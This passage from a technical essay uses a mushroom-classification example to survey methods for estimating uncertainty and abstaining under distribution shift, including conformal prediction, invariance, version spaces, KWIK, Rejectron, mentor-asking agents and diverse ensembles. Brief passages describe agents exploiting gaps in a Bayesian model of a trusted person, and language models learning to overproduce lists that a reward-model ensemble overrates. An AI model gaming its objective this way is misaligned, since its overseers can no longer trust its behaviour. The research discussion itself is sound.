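A natural compromise is to require coverage for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. With $\delta = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the sets would have to be right 95% of the time in any tenth of the forest, however someone picks that tenth. A crude way to achieve this is to use sets with ordinary coverage of 99.5%. This is enough because if the sets failed for more than 5% of a group that makes up a tenth of the forest, those failures alone would be more than 0.5% of all mushrooms. But sets with 99.5% coverage will often contain both labels, and Barber and colleagues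 proved that no method can do substantially better.

The guarantee can be achieved if the team fixes a limited number of groups in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into cells and calibrate within each, which works because each cell can contain repeated observations. Barber and colleagues consider groups of similar inputs, such as all patients within some distance of the current one. Another approach adds assumptions about the scores. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes one method that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

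Choosing the cells is another way of choosing features. The mushroom team could calibrate separately for red and brown caps, or for each gill pattern it can recognize. It can't do this for every combination of features, because twenty yes-or-no features give about a million cells. And if the team collects only under pines, the cell for mushrooms under oaks will be empty however many mushrooms it collects.

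### Reweighting for a new forest

A team that moves to another forest can't assume exchangeability, but it may be willing to assume covariate shift, under which the chance of poison for a given photograph stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to this case. Each held-back score counts in proportion to $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, the same ratio of new to old frequency as in the earlier estimate of error rates, so score $s_i$ has the weight

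$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new mushroom gets the remaining weight. Its score is unknown, so the method assumes the worst possible one. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1 - \alpha$. If the ratios are correct, the average coverage in the new forest is again at least $1 - \alpha$.

When the old and new forests overlap too little, the method produces sets that contain both labels. The ratio averages 1 in the old forest, so 999 held-back mushrooms have a total weight of about 999. If the new mushroom is of a kind that is 53 times more common in the new forest, its share of the total weight is $53/(999 + 53)$, or just over 5%. The held-back mushrooms then have less than 95% of the weight, so the set contains both labels. A photograph that could not have occurred in the old forest has an infinite ratio, so its set always contains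 both. The estimate is still valid for mushrooms under oaks, but it is uninformative.

All this requires the ratios, which the team has to estimate from photographs. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that learning under covariate shift can be very hard even with good overlap. In an example similar to theirs, an old forest contains a trillion equally common kinds of mushroom, and half are poisonous, with no pattern to which ones. The new forest contains either only the poisonous kinds or only the edible ones, so the ratio never exceeds 2. The team only has to find out which of the two it is.

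The team can do so only if a kind of mushroom it tested in the old forest turns up in the new one. Each pair of an old and a new mushroom has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching, so 10,000 tested mushrooms and 10,000 new photographs give about a one in 10,000 chance of any match. The team would need roughly a million of each for a match to be likely. Ben-David and Urner showed that the required sample grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs. The difficulty lies in learning the ratios. If someone told the team the correct ones, the problem would be easy, because all the tested kinds with a ratio above zero would have the same label.

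Covariate shift is a strong assumption about features. It requires that mushrooms with the same recorded features be equally likely to be poisonous in both forests. If the team records only colour, and poisonous brown mushrooms with odd gills are more common in the new forest, then a brown mushroom is more likely to be poisonous there and the assumption fails. Recording the gills as well would make it hold.

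But each extra feature reduces the overlap between old and new mushrooms. Suppose the team records $d$ independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the old mushrooms and 70% of the new. The weights become so uneven that, by a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 tested mushrooms are only as informative as $1{,}000/1.16^d$ equally weighted ones. That is about 51 for 20 features and less than one for 50. Recording more features therefore makes the assumption easier to justify but less useful, unless the team knows which ones to leave out. It also can't help with the invisible toxin if the extra features come from the photograph.

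### Three views of one mushroom

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, found a way to estimate a classifier's error rate from unlabelled data even if the rule from input to label has changed. They assume that the input has three parts, or views, that are statistically independent once the label is known. If the views of a mushroom were its cap, gills and smell, the colour of the cap would give no information about the smell among poisonous mushrooms, or among edible ones.

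A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose three classifiers each see one view, and each is equally accurate on poisonous and edible mushrooms. Let classifier $i$ be right with probability $(1 + a_i)/2$, so that $a_i$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two classifiers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$\frac{1 + a_i}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + a_j}{2} + \frac{1 - a_i}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - a_j}{2} = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}.$$

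The team can observe how often they agree without testing a single mushroom. Suppose the cap and gill classifiers agree on 74% of the new mushrooms, the cap and smell classifiers on 66%, and the gill and smell classifiers on 62%. The products $a_i a_j$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the cap classifier,

$$a_{\text{cap}}^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

which gives $a_{\text{cap}} = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 90%. The others come out at 80% and 70%. The same agreement rates would also result if all three classifiers were worse than chance, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the team has to assume that they are not. The full method by Steinhardt and Liang handles more labels and other measures of error, and it doesn't require equal accuracy on each label.

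Here the team doesn't have to say which features matter, but it does have to know that the three groups of features have nothing in common except the label. That assumption fails if a harmless-looking poisonous species grows in the new forest. Its cap, gills and smell would all suggest an edible mushroom, so the three classifiers would make the same mistake. If they always agreed, the calculation would give each an accuracy of 100%, even if half of their labels were wrong. The agreement rates measure how well the classifiers track something they have in common, and only the assumption lets the team conclude that this is whether the mushroom is poisonous.

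### What stays the same across forests

Several sets of training data can be more useful than one large set. Suppose the team has tested mushrooms from two forests. The rule "red ones are poisonous" is right 95% of the time in the first and 75% in the second, while "spotted ones are poisonous" is right 80% of the time in both. If the forests contribute equal numbers of mushrooms, the colour rule is right 85% of the time overall, so ordinary training will favour it. But its accuracy changed between the forests, which suggests that the link between colour and poison is at least partly spurious.

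*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, turned this idea into a training method. One of its authors was Lopez-Paz, who later co-wrote the remark about the impossibility of uncertainty estimation. The method looks for a representation $r$ for which one and the same last layer $v$ is the best in every training environment $e$,

$$v \in \arg\min_{v'} R_e(v' \circ r) \quad \text{for all } e,$$

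where $R_e$ is the error in environment $e$ and $v' \circ r$ is the classifier that applies $v'$ to the representation. In the example the method should keep the spots and drop the colour. If the chance of poison given the representation really is the same in every forest, then a classifier that states this chance will also be calibrated in a new one. In a third forest where the colour rule is right only 30% of the time, the spots rule would still be right 80% of the time, as stated.

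This assumption helps answer the question about the red mushroom without spots, because differences between environments can be evidence about which features matter. But if both forests are pine forests, we can't learn anything about oaks by comparing them.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) found that, when the representation and the classifier are linear, the method can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some mixture of spurious features can have the same relation to the label in every training environment. For example, a change in how well colour indicates poison might cancel out a change in how well cap size does.

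The problem is worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues built a classifier that very nearly satisfies the method's objective on the training environments, yet relies on spurious features in an environment that is different enough from them. The training data can't rule this classifier out, so even with several environments, two rules remain that disagree about new inputs. A team that photographed ten forests would still have to assume that the eleventh differs from them in the same ways as they differ from one another.

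### Smoothness in a chosen distance

The impossibility of conditional coverage depended on sudden jumps. A team can exclude these by assuming that similar mushrooms contain similar amounts of toxin. Let $g(x)$ be the toxin content of a mushroom with features $x$, in milligrams, and let $d$ be a distance between mushrooms. The function $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\, d(x, x')$$

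for every pair of mushrooms. Suppose a model $f$ predicts the toxin content and is itself Lipschitz with constant $L_f$. At a tested mushroom $x_i$, its error $e_i = |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|$ is known. For a new mushroom $x$, we can split the error into three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
|f(x) - g(x)| &\le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| + |g(x_i) - g(x)| \\
&\le e_i + (L_f + L)\, d(x, x_i).
\end{aligned}$$

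If the error at the tested mushroom was 0.1 milligrams and both constants are 1, the prediction for a mushroom at a distance of 0.2 is off by at most 0.5 milligrams. At a distance of 5, it could be off by 10.1 milligrams, which may be more than any mushroom contains. The bound holds for each input separately and widens as inputs become less familiar, which is what people want from an uncertainty estimate.

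The features return through the distance. Take the weighted distance from earlier, in which feature $j$ has the weight $w_j$, and compare two mushrooms that differ only in that feature. The Lipschitz condition becomes

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\sqrt{w_j}\;|x_j - x'_j|.$$

So $L\sqrt{w_j}$ is the most that the toxin content can change when feature $j$ changes by one unit. A weight of zero means the feature is irrelevant. By choosing a distance and a constant, the team caps the effect of every feature, including those that never varied in its data. If the type of tree has a weight of zero, mushrooms under oaks get the same tight bounds as mushrooms under pines, but if it has a large weight, the bounds for mushrooms under oaks are too wide to be useful.

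The training data can rule out values of $L$ that are too small. For example, if two mushrooms at a distance of 1 differ in toxin content by 3 milligrams, $L$ must be at least 3. But the data can't confirm that any value is large enough, because toxin content might change more steeply between the tested mushrooms.

### Knowing when to ask

A smoothness assumption also underlies the most developed theory of abstaining by consulting an expert. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that meets $T$ inputs in turn. For each, it either takes an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the chance that action $y$ avoids irreparable harm on input $x$ at step $t$. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action, the assumption is

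$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. If an expert has told the picker to discard one mushroom, following that advice for a similar mushroom is almost as safe as asking again.

Plaut and colleagues proved that with local generalization alone, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of inputs can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next. With a million inputs, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action causes harm with an average probability of only 0.000025. But an agent that asks in very few sections must guess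 in the others and will be wrong about half the time, so its chance of getting through all million inputs safely is about four in a million.

The situation improves if the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn in the usual sense, either for any sequence of inputs or for inputs that are not too concentrated. An ordinary learning algorithm then proposes an action for each input. The agent finds the nearest past input on which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if that input is too far away. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance limit bounds the harm from each one. As $T$ grows, the extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of inputs on which the agent asks for help.

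*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and who must also achieve something useful. For avoiding catastrophe, its upper bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of features. An agent that takes many features into account finds most situations unfamiliar, so it may need to ask far more often. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million inputs is 3% of them with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred.

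The designer again chooses which features to use. In Plaut and colleagues' example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, local generalization may fail when the encoding treats size as an ordinary number, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. They stress that the agent only needs to be able to find out how far an input is from the nearest relevant past one, and doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$.

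This makes the assumption easier to satisfy but moves the difficulty to choosing how to measure distance. An encoding that places inputs far apart when they differ in dangerous ways may well exist, but the agent has to measure distances in that encoding. Plaut accepts that perfect distances are unrealistic and describes it as an open question whether existing detectors compute distances in a suitable space.

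Plaut's own results from CoinRun, the video game in which the agent learned to run to the right wall, are not encouraging. When the agent could hand over to an expert, an ensemble and a detector that draws a boundary around familiar inputs did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked when the agent's top probability was low. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, which favours levels where the agent has been active for a long time. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in the game. He suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than detectors usually face. A distance that gives every part of the picture similar weight would barely change when the coin moves.

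Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. It learns about the reward for acting only when it acts. They assume that this reward is positive at one fully familiar input and is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so acting at a distance $\rho$ from that input can lose at most $L\rho$. Their algorithm experiments only within a limited distance of the familiar input, and this distance grows with the planned number of inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero as that number grows, although slowly if there are many features.

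They also show that caution stops helping when every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose all $T$ inputs lie at a distance $T$ from it. In one possible world, acting always earns 1, and in another it always earns $1 - LT$. An agent that never acts gives up a total reward of $T$ in the first world, while one that acts even once may lose $LT - 1$ in the second. The agent can only tell the two worlds apart by acting, so no algorithm can do well in both. Similarly, a mushroom picker who finds only unfamiliar mushrooms must either go hungry or take a risk she can't estimate.

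### The assumptions side by side

In the mushroom example, the assumptions compare as follows.

| Assumption | What follows from it | What it claims about features | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | The rate of unseen kinds, and label sets with guaranteed average coverage | Nothing that sets the new mushrooms apart from the old ones matters | The picker moves from pines to oaks |
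| Covariate shift with overlap and known ratios | The same average coverage in the new forest | The recorded features fix the chance of poison, and all their combinations could have occurred before | A hidden toxin changes the rule, or a photograph has no counterpart in the old forest |
| Three independent views | The average error rate, from unlabelled mushrooms | The cap, gills and smell have only the label in common | A harmless-looking poisonous species misleads all three classifiers |
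| Invariance across environments | Stated probabilities that remain calibrated in new forests | Features whose relation to poison was stable in training will keep that relation | The team sampled too few forests, or only pine forests |
| Smoothness in a chosen distance | An error bound for each mushroom | No feature has more than a stated effect | The distance gives too little weight to the gills |

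## Can a system keep every rule that fits and abstain when they disagree?

A team that doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions could list every rule that might connect photographs with poison, cross out those that the tested mushrooms contradict, and have the classifier give a label only when all the remaining rules agree. The team would then need to know which features might matter, but not which ones do.

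### The version space

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidate rules. Those that label every training example correctly make up the version space,

$$V = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Suppose the only candidates are "red ones are poisonous" and "spotted ones are poisonous". Both fit the mushrooms from the pine forest, so both are in $V$. They give different labels to a red mushroom without spots, so the classifier abstains. If a laboratory then finds poison in this mushroom, the team can remove the spots rule, and the classifier never abstains again.

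The team may also want to consider combinations of features. Colour and spots allow four kinds of mushroom, so there are $2^4 = 16$ rules that use only these two features. The training data show whether two of these kinds are poisonous, which leaves four rules: colour alone, spots alone, either one, or only both together. One test is no longer enough to identify the rule, because if the red plain mushroom is poisonous, "colour alone" and "either one" both remain, and they disagree about brown mushrooms with spots.

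Now suppose the poison really comes from patches of acid soil, and in the pine forest only the red spotted mushrooms grew on them. None of the candidate rules involves soil. When a picker finds a plain brown mushroom on acid soil in another wood, every remaining rule labels it edible, so the classifier does too, without any warning.

If the true rule is among the candidates and the training labels contain no errors, the true rule is always in $V$, so any label on which all of $V$ agrees must be correct. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) call this the unanimity principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. They add that no method with the same candidates can answer more often without risking a mistake, because at least two answers remain possible for every input on which $V$ disagrees.

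This guarantee is stronger than conformal prediction's guarantee of average coverage. It applies to each mushroom separately, wherever the mushroom grew and however the team chose its examples, but it depends on the list of candidate rules.

Khani and colleagues applied the principle to programs that translate questions into database queries. They assumed that each word contributes a fixed set of symbols to the query. A program given the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" can then produce the query for "area of Ohio" by taking the symbols for "cities in Ohio", subtracting those for "cities in Iowa" and adding those for "area of Iowa". Every word-to-symbol table that fits the three examples gives this result, so the program doesn't need to work out what each word contributes. There may be infinitely many such tables, but under a slightly relaxed version of the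 problem the program needs to compare only two, chosen at random in a suitable way. With probability 1, these two agree only if all the others do.

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The program gave a complete query for 59% of the test questions, and all of these queries were correct. The best existing system was right on 91.1% of the questions but offered no guarantee. Khani and colleagues acknowledge that real questions violated some of the proof's assumptions, so the proof did not guarantee that every query would be correct. With about 165 queries, all correct, the true error rate could still be up to 1.8% at the 95% confidence level.

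The method can also tolerate a limited number of wrong training labels by keeping every rule that conflicts with no more labels than that limit. It therefore keeps more rules, which agree on fewer inputs, so the program abstains more often.

### Learning from each abstention

A system that asks an expert whenever it abstains should gradually need to ask less. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) bases a learning framework, KWIK, on this idea. At each step the learner receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen, and either answers or abstains. If it abstains, it observes the correct answer. With high probability it must never give a wrong answer, and there must be a limit on how many times it abstains.

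With finitely many candidate rules and noiseless labels, that limit is $|\mathcal{H}| - 1$. The learner abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so the expert's answer eliminates at least one of them, and the true rule always survives. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The learner sees who is present and predicts whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, even though more than a million groups could be in the bar.

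The number of candidate rules can also be infinite. Suppose the toxin content of a mushroom is the sum of fixed amounts for redness, spots and odd gills. One mushroom with all three features contains 3 milligrams, and another that is only red contains 1. A brown mushroom with spots and odd gills must then contain 2 milligrams, although nobody has tested one. A mushroom with only odd gills could contain anything between 0 and 2 milligrams, so the learner abstains. Li, Littman and Walsh use the same arithmetic for the cost of routes through a network. Without noise, such a learner abstains at most as many times as there are features.

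This example shows how an assumption about the form of the rule can produce informative estimates for unfamiliar inputs. If "grows under oaks" is a fourth feature, the learner abstains on the first mushroom from the oak wood, but testing that mushroom determines how much oaks contribute for every later one. One test is enough only because the contributions add up; if oaks could affect red and brown mushrooms differently, the learner would need more tests.

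Noise makes learning slower. Suppose all plain brown mushrooms look alike to the learner, and it has to estimate the share that are poisonous to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The bound is then

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

abstentions for this one kind of mushroom.

The limit on abstentions applies even if the true rule is not a candidate, although the answers may then be wrong. The learner sees an expert's label only when it abstains, so it can discover that the true rule is missing only if those labels eventually contradict every candidate. If every candidate wrongly labels plain brown mushrooms edible, the learner never asks about one, and nobody corrects the mistake.

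### The price of a longer list

One remedy is to add more candidate rules, including rules about soil. This makes the list more likely to contain the true rule, but it also gives the rules more opportunities to disagree. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum describe an extreme case in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Suppose exactly one combination of 20 yes-or-no features is poisonous, so there are $2^{20}$ candidate rules, one for each combination. A learner that must never make a mistake has to abstain on every new combination until it meets the poisonous one, which could take 1,048,575 abstentions.

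If the learner may make one mistake, it doesn't have to abstain at all in this case. It labels every mushroom edible until one turns out to be poisonous, and then it knows the rule. Sayedi and colleagues show that one permitted mistake reduces the limit for any finite set of candidates to about $\sqrt{2|\mathcal{H}|}$, or roughly 1,400 abstentions for a million rules. With $k$ permitted mistakes the limit is

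$$(k + 1)\,|\mathcal{H}|^{1/(k+1)},$$

which is 300 for a million rules and two mistakes. The learner goes along with the majority of the remaining rules as long as few of them dissent. If the majority is wrong, only the few dissenters survive, so the learner has very little left to find out.

How useful such a system is depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A spam filter that misclassifies an email usually does little harm, but eating a misidentified mushroom can be fatal.

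### A basket chosen by an adversary

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which no expert labels the inputs on which the system abstains. In the mushroom example, the team has a set of labelled mushrooms from the old forest and a basket of unlabelled ones from the new forest. An adversary who knows the trained classifier may have filled the basket. The true rule must be the same in both forests and belong to a known set of candidates with finite VC dimension $d$.

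Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled mushrooms.
2. It searches for a candidate that agrees with $h$ on all the old mushrooms but disagrees with it on as many of the new ones as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the basket, it rejects every mushroom on which they differ and repeats the search on the rest.
4. Otherwise it stops, and $h$ labels the mushrooms that remain.

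Suppose $h$ is the colour rule, and 300 of the 1,000 mushrooms in the basket are either red and plain or brown and spotted. The spots rule disagrees with $h$ on all 300, so Rejectron rejects them. If $h$ were wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the mushrooms Rejectron still accepted, the true rule would disagree with $h$ that often, and the search would have continued.

With $n$ labelled mushrooms and $n$ unlabelled ones drawn from the new forest, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

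$$\text{errors in the new forest} \le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \text{rejections in the old forest} \le \varepsilon^*,$$

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$, a million mushrooms of each sort and $\delta = 5\%$, the system mislabels at most 6.8% of the mushrooms in the new forest and rejects at most 3.4% of those in the old forest. With 100,000 of each sort, the limits rise to about 20% and 10%. For some sets of candidates, no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors.

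The theorem limits rejections only in the old forest. In the new forest, the rejection rate can be higher by as much as the largest difference between the two forests in the probability of any given set of photographs. If the forests have no photographs in common, that difference is 100%, so Rejectron may reject the whole basket. The guarantee can hold for arbitrary inputs without contradicting the sceptical argument because it may be uninformative in an unfamiliar forest.

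Examining the whole basket also lets Rejectron catch errors that a detector examining one photograph at a time would miss. If an adversary finds one photograph that $h$ mislabels and submits it a thousand times, the copies push the disagreement above $\varepsilon$. Similarly, lung scans of patients with a new disease might look normal individually but suspicious as a group. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten lower-case letters. A variant of Rejectron rejected mostly capitals and repeated adversarial examples, and the classifier labelled the remaining letters with high accuracy.

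But a picker with a single unusual mushroom gets less protection. If only three mushrooms in a basket of 1,000 are red and plain, the disagreement is 0.3%, and with $\varepsilon = 3\%$ Rejectron accepts all three. The strict version space would abstain on each.

These numbers also depend on some candidate being exactly right. If the best candidate is instead wrong about up to 1% of the mushrooms in each forest, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of the square root of that error rate, which is 10%.

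### Giving the candidates weights

Bayesian methods keep all the candidates too, but they give each one a weight. A prior $w(h)$ states how plausible the rule $h$ is before the team has seen any data, and Bayes' rule then multiplies this weight by the probability of the data under the rule. If the colour rule and the spots rule fit the data equally well, the second factor is the same for both, so

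$$\frac{w(\text{colour} \mid \text{data})}{w(\text{spots} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{w(\text{colour})}{w(\text{spots})}.$$

A botanist who starts with 90% for the colour rule and 10% for the spots rule therefore gives the red mushroom without spots a 90% chance of being poisonous. The photographs from the pine forest don't affect this estimate, and a million more wouldn't either. The estimate is informative, and it would be calibrated over many forests if the colour rule were true in nine out of ten of them. If she gave a rule about soil a prior weight of zero, its weight would stay at zero whatever she observed.

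For decisions with severe consequences, averaging over the rules may be too risky. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among plausible models of its environment. It ranks the models by their current weight and keeps the top ones until together they have more than a share $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value in whichever of these models is least favourable to it,

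$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$.

Suppose an agent gives the spots rule 90% weight and the colour rule 10%. Eating an edible mushroom is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth close to 0, and leaving a mushroom alone is worth 0.5. On average, eating the red plain mushroom is worth about 0.9, so an ordinary agent would eat it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps both rules and leaves the mushroom alone, because eating it is worth almost nothing if the colour rule is true. With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent would keep only the spots rule and eat the mushroom.

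An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor when the mentor's policy seems likely to earn clearly more than the agent's own plan would in the worst case. Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that for any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers don't specify which events they fear.

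All of this requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter regard this requirement as harmless if the models include, roughly, every environment that a computer program can simulate. These models would include rules about soil, oaks and even grue. However, no computer could do the calculation exactly, and the agent still has to weight the models.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, discuss a common way to weight programs, which is to halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program's length depends on the programming language, and they concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. This is Goodman's problem again, since a language with "grue" as a basic term would make rules about grue shorter than rules about green.

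Their own system imitates a human demonstrator. It considers several models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help, so it never asks when the models agree. If one model of a mycologist gives a 90% chance that she would eat a certain mushroom and another gives 20%, the imitator eats it 20% of the time. It discards it 10% of the time, the lower of the two models' probabilities for discarding, and asks her the remaining 70% of the time.

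In a simulation, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients with different tastes. The imitator had $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models of the agent, one of them correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her for help an average of about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of the requests, and no client left. Cohen and colleagues advise setting the threshold for considering a model a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe, that weight is about $10^{-30}$ under the halving rule, so the imitator would have to consider an enormous number of implausible models and might ask for help very often.

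Ignoring implausible models is also risky when another system optimizes against the estimate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an agent that seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a model of a trusted person. It warns that if this model is an ordinary Bayesian average, the agent can exploit strange actions that the average has not quite ruled out. The pessimistic imitator prevents this if the threshold is small enough, but the agent must then be able to refuse to act, which may require a person to always be available.

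### Ensembles of networks

No team can list all the rules a neural network could represent, so engineers use an ensemble as a sample of the version space. The members of such a sample can disagree. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting values and did almost equally well on familiar data. The networks' results varied much more when they were tested on altered photographs or, for a medical task, on eye scans from a type of camera absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that are equally good on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

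An ensemble can reveal this only if its members rely on different features. Suppose that 99% of training runs in the pine forest produce a network that relies on colour, and 1% produce one that relies on spots. An ensemble of ten would then consist entirely of colour networks about 90% of the time, and all ten would give the same confident answer for the red mushroom without spots. The team would need to train 299 networks for a 95% chance of including one that relies on spots. Training doesn't sample evenly from the rules that fit, so the members may agree because it favours easy features.

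The problem is worse if the networks have a common origin. Large models are usually pretrained on a broad collection of data before engineers adapt them to a particular task. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) studied ensembles of reward models adapted from the same pretrained model. A reward model predicts which of several texts people will prefer, and engineers use its scores to train a language model. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan summarizes the project as "figuring out how uncertain language models should be about the quality of various answers".

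Gleave and Irving adapted one pretrained language model several times, with different starting values for the last layer and different samples of the preference data. The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was only weakly related to how wrong they were. Using this disagreement to choose new examples for people to label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suggested that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

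Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Helping or Herding?* They compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in later training. When they trained language models to score well on these ensembles, separate pretraining gave better results, and both types of ensemble were better than a single reward model. But even the members of the more varied ensembles shared some errors. For example, they could all overrate lists, and the language model learned to produce more of them. The members did not disagree about these answers, so disagreement could not be used to detect the error.

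These two studies used models that are now several generations old, so their measurements may not carry over to current systems. But in the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, ensembles of image classifiers also detected foreign inputs only slightly better than a single network. Averaging several networks clearly helps, but these gains are much too small to suggest that the ensembles covered all the rules that fit.

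### Training models to disagree

If ordinary training keeps finding the colour rule, engineers can reward a second network for finding something else. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Agree to Disagree*, under the name D-BAT. The first network trains as usual. The second must also get the training labels right, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled photographs. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of "poisonous" according to the two networks, the penalty for each unlabelled photograph is

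$$-\ln\big[p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)p_2\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks' labels would differ if each label were drawn at random from its network's probabilities. Suppose the first network has learned the colour rule and gives a red plain mushroom a 95% chance of being poisonous. If the second network also gives 95%, the penalty is 2.35. If the second network has instead learned the spots rule and gives 5%, the penalty is 0.10. Both rules fit the training data, so the penalty can lead the second network to learn the spots rule.

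*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a related method called DivDis, which trains several output layers on top of one network. It penalizes the mutual information between the layers' labels for unlabelled photographs, a measure of how much one layer's label reveals about another's. If the photographs include all four combinations of colour and spots in equal numbers, two layers that both use colour share one bit of information, while a colour layer and a spots layer share none. The team then tests a few mushrooms to choose between the layers.

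The penalties also define diversity differently. DivDis penalises shared information, and two layers that always give opposite labels share as much information as two that always agree, so it favours independent layers, whereas D-BAT favours opposite labels. This can make D-BAT's networks disagree too much. If the unlabelled photographs include ordinary red spotted mushrooms under oaks, its penalty rewards a network that calls them edible, and the ensemble will then disagree about every mushroom in the oak wood, whether or not the trees matter. Lee and colleagues also have to keep each layer's share of "poisonous" labels close to a plausible value in DivDis, since a layer that always gives the same label shares no information with any other.

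Both methods resemble Rejectron, which also searches for a rule that fits the old examples but disagrees with the first rule about the new ones. Rejectron's proof assumes that the search finds the candidate with the most disagreement. Training a network doesn't guarantee this, so a second network's failure to disagree doesn't prove that no other rule fits. The methods also need unlabelled photographs in which the relevant features don't always occur together. If red and spotted always go together in the new photographs as well, the penalty doesn't make the second network any more likely to use spots.

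### Inductive ambiguity and model splintering

Taylor and colleagues proposed studying how a system could notice that its training data don't determine the label of a new input, a problem they call inductive ambiguity identification. A version space does this for a short list of rules, so much of the remaining difficulty is finding a suitable list for a system that handles complicated inputs.

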